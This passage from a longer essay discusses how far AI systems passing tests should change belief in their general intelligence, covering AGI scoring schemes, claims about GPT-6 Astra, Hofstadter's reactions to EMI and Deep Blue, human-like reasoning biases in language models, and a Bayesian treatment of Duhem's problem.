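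Researchers who helped establish the term don't clearly support either side. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do himself, but faster. A machine that can do what Goertzel can do already meets the standard set by Chen and his co-authors.

### A definition with a score

Much of this dispute would be easier to settle with a list of the abilities that count. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, provide one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and give each ability ten points, so a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. They leave out physical skills and specialised job knowledge because they want the score to reflect the mental abilities of a single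 educated person rather than a system's economic value.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
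| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. GPT-5 gets both points for theory of mind but misses the one for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. It gets none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. It also scores zero for storing memories, which involves tasks such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday or the plot of a film it saw last weekend.

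An average score can hide the complete lack of an ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, when it loses only a tenth of the marks for this. If the system were perfect at everything else, it would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, so it would not qualify, but readers could easily take 90% to mean that it was almost AGI.

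Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix this with a family of averages. If the ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 1, then

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities pull the result down more, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Fourati takes the mean of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in the figures he used, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

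The idea is sound, but the 24% depends heavily on what replaces scores of zero. The formula doesn't work with a zero when p is negative, so Fourati uses 0.0001% instead. Using 1% would raise GPT-5's score to about 36%, and nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between 0.0001% and 1%. Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier reasoning benchmark, but the match means little if a different replacement value could have removed it.

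Hendrycks and colleagues' standard is also stricter than Chen and his co-authors' in one respect. Under it, a deaf adult would lose points for hearing and someone with severe amnesia would lose points for memory, yet we don't conclude that either lacks general intelligence. David Duffy makes a similar point on Daily Nous, comparing language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. A model could therefore have general intelligence in Chen and his co-authors' sense and still fall well short of AGI in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense. GPT-5's profile is still unlike an ordinary human one, because the model scored below half marks on five abilities while getting full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

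In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The definition is a list of tasks that anyone can try by hand, so outsiders could score a newer model themselves.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called the definition "blurry" and said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. That is a prediction about what people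 will say, and it could come true even if no one agrees on what the models can do.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned Astra's training on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia makes. This was his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026). In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

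Both men have a financial interest in the claim, which is a good reason to want independent evidence but doesn't show they are wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has the same interest, but according to Information Age he recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

A larger problem is that neither claim can be checked. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Marcus made the same complaint about Huang within hours, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of replacing the definition he had helped write with a harder list of tasks.

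Information Age also interviewed two Australian sceptics. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would be a better objection than the lack of a great discovery, because under Chen and his co-authors' second premise, a machine's lack of an ability can be excused only if individual people lack it too. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge by. That is a reason to withhold judgement, not to confidently claim or deny that Astra is AGI.

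### From a narrow conclusion to a broad one

The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These tests include the coffee test, in which a machine makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it does the jobs that people are paid to do. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a system can create something its designers cannot explain, the society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. It notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

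The available results vary, and the society lists 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Each can support a narrow conclusion if it comes with a suitable human baseline. The ARC-AGI-3 result has a baseline from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. This result supports the conclusion that Astra, with suitable software, can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game in about as many moves as people need, or fewer. ARC Prize warns that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

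*Pathways to AGI* (2026) says benchmarks are probably necessary for any claim of AGI but not sufficient. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further, arguing that better scores are no evidence that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't cover all of them. That seems too strong, because a test can provide evidence without covering every requirement. If learning from experience is one requirement, doing well on a good test of it is some evidence of general intelligence, just as passing an eyesight test is some evidence that a person is fit to drive, though we would still want to see them drive.

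The broad conclusion also requires a single system to show all the abilities. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model generated the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and check it. Generating the proof therefore shouldn't be counted among Astra's abilities. Scores that one model gets in different harnesses need the same care.

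The most useful missing evidence may be about memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. Many systems now keep written notes and consult them later. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores memories in its network or in notes, as long as it learns and adapts the way a user would expect, but Reynolds describes long inputs and external retrieval as ways to fake persistence. Testers could give Astra, with its notes, the memory tasks that GPT-5 failed, including those that involve more than facts, such as applying a format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. If Astra did as well as an educated adult, critics could no longer claim that it doesn't remember, though they could still say that it remembers differently from people.

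## Concluding that the task or the human mind is simpler than we thought

Someone who accepts a pass may come away thinking less of the ability instead of more of the machine. People who react this way often run together three claims:

1. The task needs less than we believed.
2. People do the task by simpler means than we believed.
3. Human intelligence as a whole is less than we believed.

When a simple program matches people at a task, its success directly supports only the conclusion that the task is simpler than we thought. Suppose a fifty-line program fills in templates to write horoscopes that readers can't tell from an astrologer's. We would learn that writing an acceptable horoscope takes no knowledge of astrology. To find out whether astrologers also fill in templates, we would have to study astrologers. Even if they do, that would reveal little about how they think during other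 tasks.

### Hofstadter and the music program

Douglas Hofstadter made all three claims about music, at least in his gloomier moods. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program would compose beautiful music for a long time. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he recalls calling it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a cheap desktop machine might soon produce pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?*, he also speculated that a program able to compose deep and original music would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness.

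In 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka, a Polish dance, composed by a program called EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence). Its creator, the composer David Cope, feeds it several similar pieces by one composer. EMI looks for patterns characteristic of that composer, cuts the music into fragments and recombines them in a way that preserves those patterns. Hofstadter compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, because each fragment has to join smoothly with its neighbours and sit roughly where it sat in the original piece.

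Hofstadter knew Chopin's mazurkas well and expected to see through the imitation. He played the piece several times and noticed small flaws, but it seemed to him to express something. In his longer account, *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he says he might not have taken it for a lost work by Chopin, but would easily have believed that a music student who loved Chopin had written it.

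Other listeners had similar trouble. When Hofstadter played short pieces by Bach and by EMI at his lectures, about a third of the audience usually misidentified the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for EMI's. Johnson (1997), in *Music by the numbers*, reported on a contest in which the audience mistook EMI's piece for Bach. These informal votes on a few pieces are weak evidence about how often EMI would fool people, but they show that Hofstadter was not unusually easy to impress.

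He saw three possible conclusions: Chopin, music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought. The first is about how Chopin composed. If a program could produce such pieces without feeling anything, Chopin might have been only a very fluent craftsman. The second would mean that the task is simpler than we thought, and the third that the human mind is.

EMI supports a limited version of the claim that the task is simpler than we thought. It shows that a new piece in an existing style can move a listener even though its composer felt nothing. But EMI needed Chopin's music to work from. In *Then Play On*, a reader called Bill, commenting on Pollack, says he would be truly amazed if a computer that had only the music before Beethoven produced something like Beethoven. Inventing a style may take much more than continuing one. Another reader recognised most of the small segments that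 EMI had reused, and thought the composers' hearts still shone through. If so, some of the feeling in EMI's mazurka may have come from Chopin.

Cope says that composers rarely invent new sounds and mostly recombine what they have heard. Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?* reports his view that great composers do this without knowing it. He may well be right, but EMI's success is poor evidence for it, since the program would work just as well if Chopin had composed in an entirely different way.

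### Chess without deep thought

Hofstadter had already gone through a milder version of this with chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been more careful in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, where he said that a solution to the problem of computer chess would force us either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

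In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. He imagined such a program declining a game because it would rather talk about poetry, in a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter (2001) admits that the prediction was very wrong, and says he drew some of his ideas from an article by Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess master.

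IBM's Deep Blue was built only to play chess. It examined about 200 million possibilities a second, but Davis points out that it could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one (it can't). Horgan reports in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match with Garry Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. It won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½, according to Friedel (2026) in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*.

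After the match that Deep Blue lost, Hofstadter said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't. He added that Kasparov may still be a deep thinker, because one can play chess without deep thought, much as planes fly without flapping their wings. This conclusion is careful because he lowered his estimate of how much thought chess requires without changing his opinion of Kasparov's method or of the human mind.

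The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he says that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter treats thinking as one method among several, like flapping, while McDermott treats it as the result, like flying, so they could agree on every fact about Deep Blue and still disagree about whether it thinks.

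Chess needed less understanding than people believed, but Deep Blue made up for its lack of understanding with an enormous amount of calculation. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. He later said he hadn't realised that brute force, rather than skill at choosing which moves to consider, would bring computers level with people. He still credited Deep Blue with some thinking, because it discarded useless moves as well as calculating quickly. The 1958 expectation failed because it assumed that a successful machine would have to play somewhat as people do.

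### Why we misjudge how hard a task is

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Deep Blue fits this pattern well. McDermott notes that it could win a game of chess but couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up.

Moravec argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, and that we do both without noticing the work. Abstract thought is recent, so we do it slowly and it feels hard. If he was right, how hard a task feels to us is a bad guide to how much computation it needs. We should then be less surprised than we usually are when an AI succeeds at a task that people find exhausting.

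Moravec's observation has exceptions. Language, like chess, is recent in evolutionary terms, yet computers mastered chess decades before they could hold a fluent conversation. We also tend to remember the tasks that fit the pattern and overlook those that don't, such as adding two small numbers, which is easy for both people and machines, or proving a famous conjecture, which is hard for both. The observation is best taken as a warning about our intuitions, since we can't use it to predict which tasks will turn out to be simple.

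### Reading and writing without concentrating

Sarah Constantin made the claim about method in a 2019 blog post called *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. OpenAI had just published text samples from GPT-2, an early language model. The samples looked normal to Constantin when she skimmed them and absurd when she read them carefully. In one, scientists name unicorns after their distinctive horn, and in the next sentence the animals have four horns. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look.

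She concludes that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test against people on autopilot. She argues that the model couldn't check whether its sentences made sense and inattentive readers didn't notice, so producing text that satisfies such readers doesn't require reasoning. This part of her argument is about the task, and her examples support it, though OpenAI had picked the samples.

Constantin also thinks people often talk and write this way. She cites the economist Robin Hanson, who says most of the students whose essays he marks have learned which words go together but not the concepts behind them. Most students get an exam question wrong when the answer differs from what those associations suggest. She adds that many job applicants who impressed her in conversation couldn't solve a simple maths problem.

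There is better evidence that people read without thinking than that they write without thinking. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. So people sometimes read a sentence without checking it. But a reader's failure to notice an absurdity doesn't show that the writer wasn't thinking. One commenter on the post objects that GPT-2's text contradicts itself in ways that are rare in human writing, even online. If distracted people wrote as GPT-2 did, their emails should contain contradictions like its four-horned unicorns. Other commenters said they could easily judge intelligence in conversation, and Constantin conceded that they might ask more probing questions than she does.

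### The same mistakes

Comparing mistakes may be a better way to investigate whether a machine and a person use the same method than comparing right answers. Two pupils can get the same right answers in different ways, but if they also make the same unusual errors, we suspect that they are using similar methods or that one copied from the other.

People are prone to belief bias, the error of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) illustrates it with two arguments. The first is "All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The second is "All insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects." Both have the same invalid form, but the first is much more tempting.

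Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared people with five language models, including GPT-3.5, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They first tested 625 people, who each answered one question on each of three tasks. On arguments like those about roses and mice, the people and all five models were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched common beliefs. The models also tended to fail on the same items as people, and were less confident on items that people took longer to answer.

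The researchers also used the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

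Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Their participants did no better than that overall, even after they added 360 people who saw only this task and could earn a bonus for a correct answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models generally did better than people, and they were also more accurate on realistic rules.

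People and the models made less similar mistakes on this task. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often chose a card like the F, which can't break the rule. Some models' errors looked more human when the researchers scored them differently. The models do resemble people, but how closely depends partly on the scoring.

Later studies have found similar biases in newer models. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 arguments to 14 models, and 12 of them did better when logic and belief agreed. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but it was under two points in the best models and reached 46.9 in the weakest. Half the arguments used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable, so the gap doesn't measure belief bias alone. Still, the best models seem to have mostly stopped making an error that people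 still make. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found that content influences other kinds of logical inference too.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines which mistakes models make. In one problem of the kind it studies, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, but this doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king in either case. The researchers used a theory of such errors to generate 383 problems and gave them to 38 models. Models that stood higher in a public ranking tended to have a larger share of mistakes that matched the theory's predictions, though the correlation was modest, at 0.36. The higher-ranked models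 were not right more often.

*Humans in Humans Out* (2023), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, used 61 problems and found human-like fallacies in 18% of cases for GPT-3, 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. This is compatible with the findings of Poddar and colleagues, since a model can make fewer mistakes of one kind while the mistakes it makes on harder problems look more human.

Models might have copied people's errors from the human-written text they learn from. Or models and people might have separately developed the habit of relying on believable conclusions, which usually works because such conclusions are usually true. Lampinen and colleagues consider both explanations and can't choose between them. If the models copied the errors, the resemblance reflects the source of their training text and is little evidence that models and people reason in the same way.

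A biased reasoner may still be able to reason logically. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a study in which Kim and colleagues examined the internal workings of language models and found reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. Something similar may be true of people, who notice whether an argument is valid, though not reliably.

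### What a machine's method can show about ours

The main objection to drawing any conclusion about people is that a machine's route to an answer reveals nothing about the human route. To see how far this is right, take a task T and some deeper capacity X, such as feeling or understanding. Before a machine passes, many people reason like this:

- Nothing can do T without X.
- People do T.
- So people use X to do it.

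If a machine does T without X, the first premise is false, but the conclusion could still be true. The objection is therefore right that we can't infer that people do T without X, just as we can't infer from aeroplanes that birds fly without flapping.

But "nothing" is too strong, because the machine has removed one reason for believing that people use X. How much this matters depends on what other reasons there are. We have other evidence about Kasparov, who can explain his plans and who, according to Davis, won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. Hofstadter had inferred the depth of Chopin's feeling largely from the music, so the program weakened his case more. He was right to say that Chopin *might* have been only a craftsman, but the program gave him no grounds to say that Chopin was one.

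All this assumes that the machine lacks X. That was easy to establish for EMI and Deep Blue, because their designers wrote down how the systems work, but it is much harder to establish for a language model.

A machine's method can also suggest a hypothesis about people, if people could carry out that method. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and nobody has shown that a grandmaster's brain could do the same. McDermott doubts that it does, but he warns that we can't rule it out by introspection, because we are unaware of most of what our minds do. He thinks it more likely that grandmasters compare the position with perhaps 10,000 others they have studied. He says a computer that did this would look just as blind as Deep Blue.

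The size of the machine also matters. EMI alarmed Hofstadter because it was so much simpler than a brain. A language model is enormous compared with EMI, so when one passes a test, that is only weak evidence that the task is simple.

### Evidence about people

Researchers have to study people to settle the claim about method, and they have done some of this for chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage largely disappeared. This supports McDermott's suggestion that strong players rely on a large store of familiar patterns, though recognising a pattern is only part of choosing a move.

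Constantin proposed testing her own claim by recording readers' brain waves to see whether signs of concentration predict who can spot machine-written text. A more direct experiment would ask people to write while doing a second task, such as remembering a list of digits. If people write mostly by association, their text should stay fluent but start to contain contradictions like GPT-2's. If their writing becomes slow and halting, ordinary writing needs more attention than she supposes. To test whether models copy their reasoning errors from people, researchers could train them on text without those errors. If the models still showed belief bias, copying couldn't fully explain it.

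People most likely use several methods. The Wason results suggest this, because participants who took longer were more accurate. But the slower participants may have been better reasoners, so it would help to randomly assign people to answer quickly or slowly.

The claim that the human mind is simpler than we thought is harder to test because its meaning is unclear. If it means that people rank lower in intelligence than we thought, it assumes a scale for ranking them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the common assumption that all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, on a single scale. Without such a scale, we can't rank a machine that beats us at chess but can't pick up a pawn as more or less intelligent than we are.

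If "the human mind is simpler than we thought" means that the mind consists of simple parts, the claim is probably true but gives no reason to think less of anyone. McDermott argues that any real explanation of intelligence must explain it in terms of steps that aren't intelligent themselves. Hofstadter accepts that we are machines, but he feared that a machine far simpler than a brain could do what matters most to us.

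By 2023 Hofstadter had moved further. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview, he says that chatbots' words are so often coherent that he has to start crediting them with meaning, and therefore with ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness, although he had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that 3n + 1 is always odd. He also said that year that the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote his book. But he changed his mind because of how very large machines performed.

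Better evidence that the human mind is simpler than we thought would come from studying many human abilities, especially inventing and learning new things, and finding that people manage most of them with simple methods. Finding that people are worse at something than we assumed would also count, and doesn't require a machine. Peter Wason's card experiments, published in the 1960s, lowered psychologists' opinion of human logic long before a computer could attempt the task. Later experiments using a drinking-age rule raised that opinion again, at least for reasoning about rules that people use in daily life.

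## How far a pass should change belief in the machine and in the test

When a machine passes a test we expected it to fail, we should become less confident in one of our beliefs, but it is often unclear which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics in 1906. To derive a prediction from a theory, a physicist also has to assume that the instruments work and that nothing unknown interferes. If the prediction fails, either the theory or one of these background assumptions is false. Duhem wrote that the experiment shows there is an error, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in Mayo, 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

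A sceptic's theory is that the machine lacks the ability, and the background assumption is that the test is valid.

Scientists have sometimes blamed a failed prediction on a background assumption rather than the theory, with good and bad results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They then found Neptune, and Gershman (2019) cites this as evidence that saving a theory in this way can lead to discoveries. Astronomers also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and scientists had to replace Newton's theory instead.

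Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish a logical form of the problem from an epistemic one. Logic alone can't identify the faulty assumption, but scientists usually have other knowledge that can justify suspecting one assumption more than another. Probability theory offers a way to use that knowledge.

### The moon and the tides

The method uses Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds. A claim with a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. To update the odds after a result, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

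The philosopher Jon Dorling applied the theorem to Duhem's problem in 1979, using a puzzle from nineteenth-century astronomy. The moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained this, but John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the observations. The prediction also assumed that nothing, such as tidal friction, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers gave up this assumption and kept the theory.

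Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, defends their choice with rough guesses at what an astronomer of the time believed. Suppose the astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. Most rival theories couldn't explain the moon's motion either, and only about 2% of the probability the astronomer gave to rivals went to those that could. After the discrepancy, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the assumption falls to 0.003.

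The assumption loses far more probability than the theory even when it starts out more probable. If we start with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption, they end at 0.56 and 0.07. The theory loses so little mainly because its rivals explain the result so badly.

A sceptic about machine intelligence doesn't have this protection, because the rival hypothesis, that the system has the ability, explains a pass very well. For cases like this, Dorling derives the rule that we should multiply the odds on the original theory by the probability that the background assumption is false. If we are 80% sure that a test is valid, the odds that the system lacks the ability should fall to a fifth of their previous value after a pass.

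The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a different method in 2001. He calculates only the effect of learning that the theory and the assumption can't both be true, and sets aside anything else the result reveals. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two methods and prefers Dorling's. The details of an AI system's answers often reveal more than the fact that it passed, which is a good reason to prefer Dorling's method for tests of AI too.

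### An illustration with one test

The numbers in this example are invented. Let C be the claim that the system has the ability, and V the claim that the test is valid for systems of its kind. Before the result, C and V are independent, so learning whether one is true would not change our confidence in the other. We assume that:

- a system with the ability passes 90% of the time, whether or not the test is valid: P(pass | C) = 0.9
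- a system without it passes a valid test 5% of the time: P(pass | not C, V) = 0.05
- a system without it passes an invalid test 70% of the time: P(pass | not C, not V) = 0.7
- the test is probably valid: P(V) = 0.8

The chance that a system without the ability passes is therefore

P(pass | not C) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18

A pass is five times as likely from a system with the ability as from one without it, since 0.9 / 0.18 = 5. Two people accept all these figures, but one starts undecided about the machine, with P(C) = 0.5, and the other starts sceptical, with P(C) = 0.02. The table shows how a pass changes the probability each gives to the four possible situations.

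| | Undecided, before | Undecided, after | Sceptic, before | Sceptic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability, test valid | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Has the ability, test invalid | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Lacks the ability, test valid | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.784 | 0.202 |
| Lacks the ability, test invalid | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.196 | 0.706 |

Adding the first two rows gives the new probability of C, and adding the first and third gives that of V. The undecided person ends with 0.83 for the ability and 0.70 for the test's validity, while the sceptic ends with 0.093 and 0.28. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, although the undecided person now thinks the machine probably has the ability and the sceptic thinks the test is probably invalid. Anyone whose initial probability for the ability is above one in six will conclude that the machine probably has it.

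The pass still raises the sceptic's probability for C more than fourfold, so leaving it at 0.02 would be a mistake. The undecided person should also trust the test a little less than before, because invalid tests are easier to pass.

The sceptic now assigns a probability of about a fifth to the third row, where the test is valid and the system passed without the ability. This row covers lucky guesses. A sceptic who suspects a lucky guess should ask for a rerun before looking for faults in the test.

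Someone who starts with P(C) = 0 will keep it at zero whatever the result, since multiplying zero by any number gives zero. A single pass lowers their V from 0.8 to 0.22, and further passes on the same test lower it almost to zero. They will stop trusting every test that a machine passes, however good the test is.

Maudlin holds that output alone can't show intelligence in a computer. He can give C any probability, but on his view a system without the ability could be as likely to pass as one with it. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a pass would give him no reason to change his estimate, though other evidence could still persuade him.

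### Several tests

If the system passes three tests, the effect depends on whether the tests could have the same flaw. Suppose first that their validity is independent, so that finding a flaw in one would give us no reason to suspect the others. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 5, and three passes multiply them by 125. Now suppose that the tests are either all valid or all invalid, perhaps because they all contain the same kind of wording cue. The chance that a system without the ability passes all three is then

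0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.069

A system with the ability passes all three with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the three passes together multiply the odds by only about 10.6.

| Starting probability of C | After one pass | After three passes, independent validity | After three passes, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.02 | 0.093 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

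Passing three independent tests is enough to convince the sceptic that the machine has the ability, but the sceptic stays doubtful if the tests share a flaw. Even someone who started with a probability of one in ten thousand would think the ability more likely than not after six passes on independent tests. Different starting opinions therefore matter less as good evidence comes in, provided that nobody starts with a probability of zero.

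Adding more tests of the same kind can become almost useless. If systems without the ability passed an invalid test 90% of the time, as often as those with it, no number of passes on tests with a shared flaw could multiply the odds that the machine has the ability by more than 5. The sceptic's probability would never exceed 0.093. The limit comes from the one-in-five chance that all the tests are invalid, and only a different kind of test can remove it.

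We rarely know whether tests share a flaw. If the sceptic thinks there is an even chance that these three do, three passes raise their estimate only to 0.29, much nearer to 0.18 than to 0.72. So even a moderate suspicion removes most of the value of the extra tests. This suspicion is often reasonable for AI benchmarks because their scores correlate strongly. A test with a different format, made by different people from unpublished material, would reduce it more than another written exam in a new subject.

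### When repeating one test is better

Philosophers who study unreliable sources have found exceptions to the rule that varied evidence is better. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model someone who is unsure of both a hypothesis and the instrument used to test it. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports correctly, and an unreliable one answers at random. Each report changes that person's opinion of both the hypothesis and the instrument, just as a pass changes our opinion of C and V.

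In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. Each instrument has a one in five chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random, 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise the probability to 0.80, but one positive report from each of two instruments raises it only to 0.77. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so the second report makes us more confident that the instrument is reliable.

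This exception depends on how a source goes wrong. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) shows that varied evidence is again better if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random, though he finds complications when sources are only partly independent. An invalid AI test is usually closer to a biased source than to a random one. A system that has learned to exploit a wording cue will exploit it again on the next run, so a second pass does little to show that the test is sound.

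*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) uses a more realistic model, in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones don't always give the biased answer. In our illustration, likewise, valid tests sometimes pass a system without the ability, and invalid tests sometimes fail it. Varied tests are always better there, because a system with the ability does equally well on valid and invalid tests. If an invalid test tended to fail systems with the ability, for example because its layout confused them, repeated passes could be evidence that the test was valid.

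People seem to lose trust in sources much as the sceptic loses trust in the test. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants at first thought a source less reliable when it supported an unlikely hypothesis. This reaction is reasonable as long as people also revise their opinion of the hypothesis.

### Where the numbers come from

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo criticizes Dorling's method as a homework problem, in which we know the verdict that scientists reached and have to find probabilities that produce it. If we swapped all the theory's figures with the assumption's, the same theorem would justify the opposite verdict. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who adopted the method in a 1989 textbook, claimed that its success with historical cases shows that the Bayesian account of science is essentially correct. Mayo replies that reproducing verdicts shows little if the method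 could have reproduced their opposites as easily.

This is a strong objection to using the method as proof that past scientists were rational, but a weaker one to using it to find out what two people disagree about. The undecided person and the sceptic in the illustration agree about the test and differ only about the machine, so they should discuss their reasons for starting at 0.5 and 0.02. If two people start with the same opinion of the machine and still disagree after the pass, they must disagree about the test.

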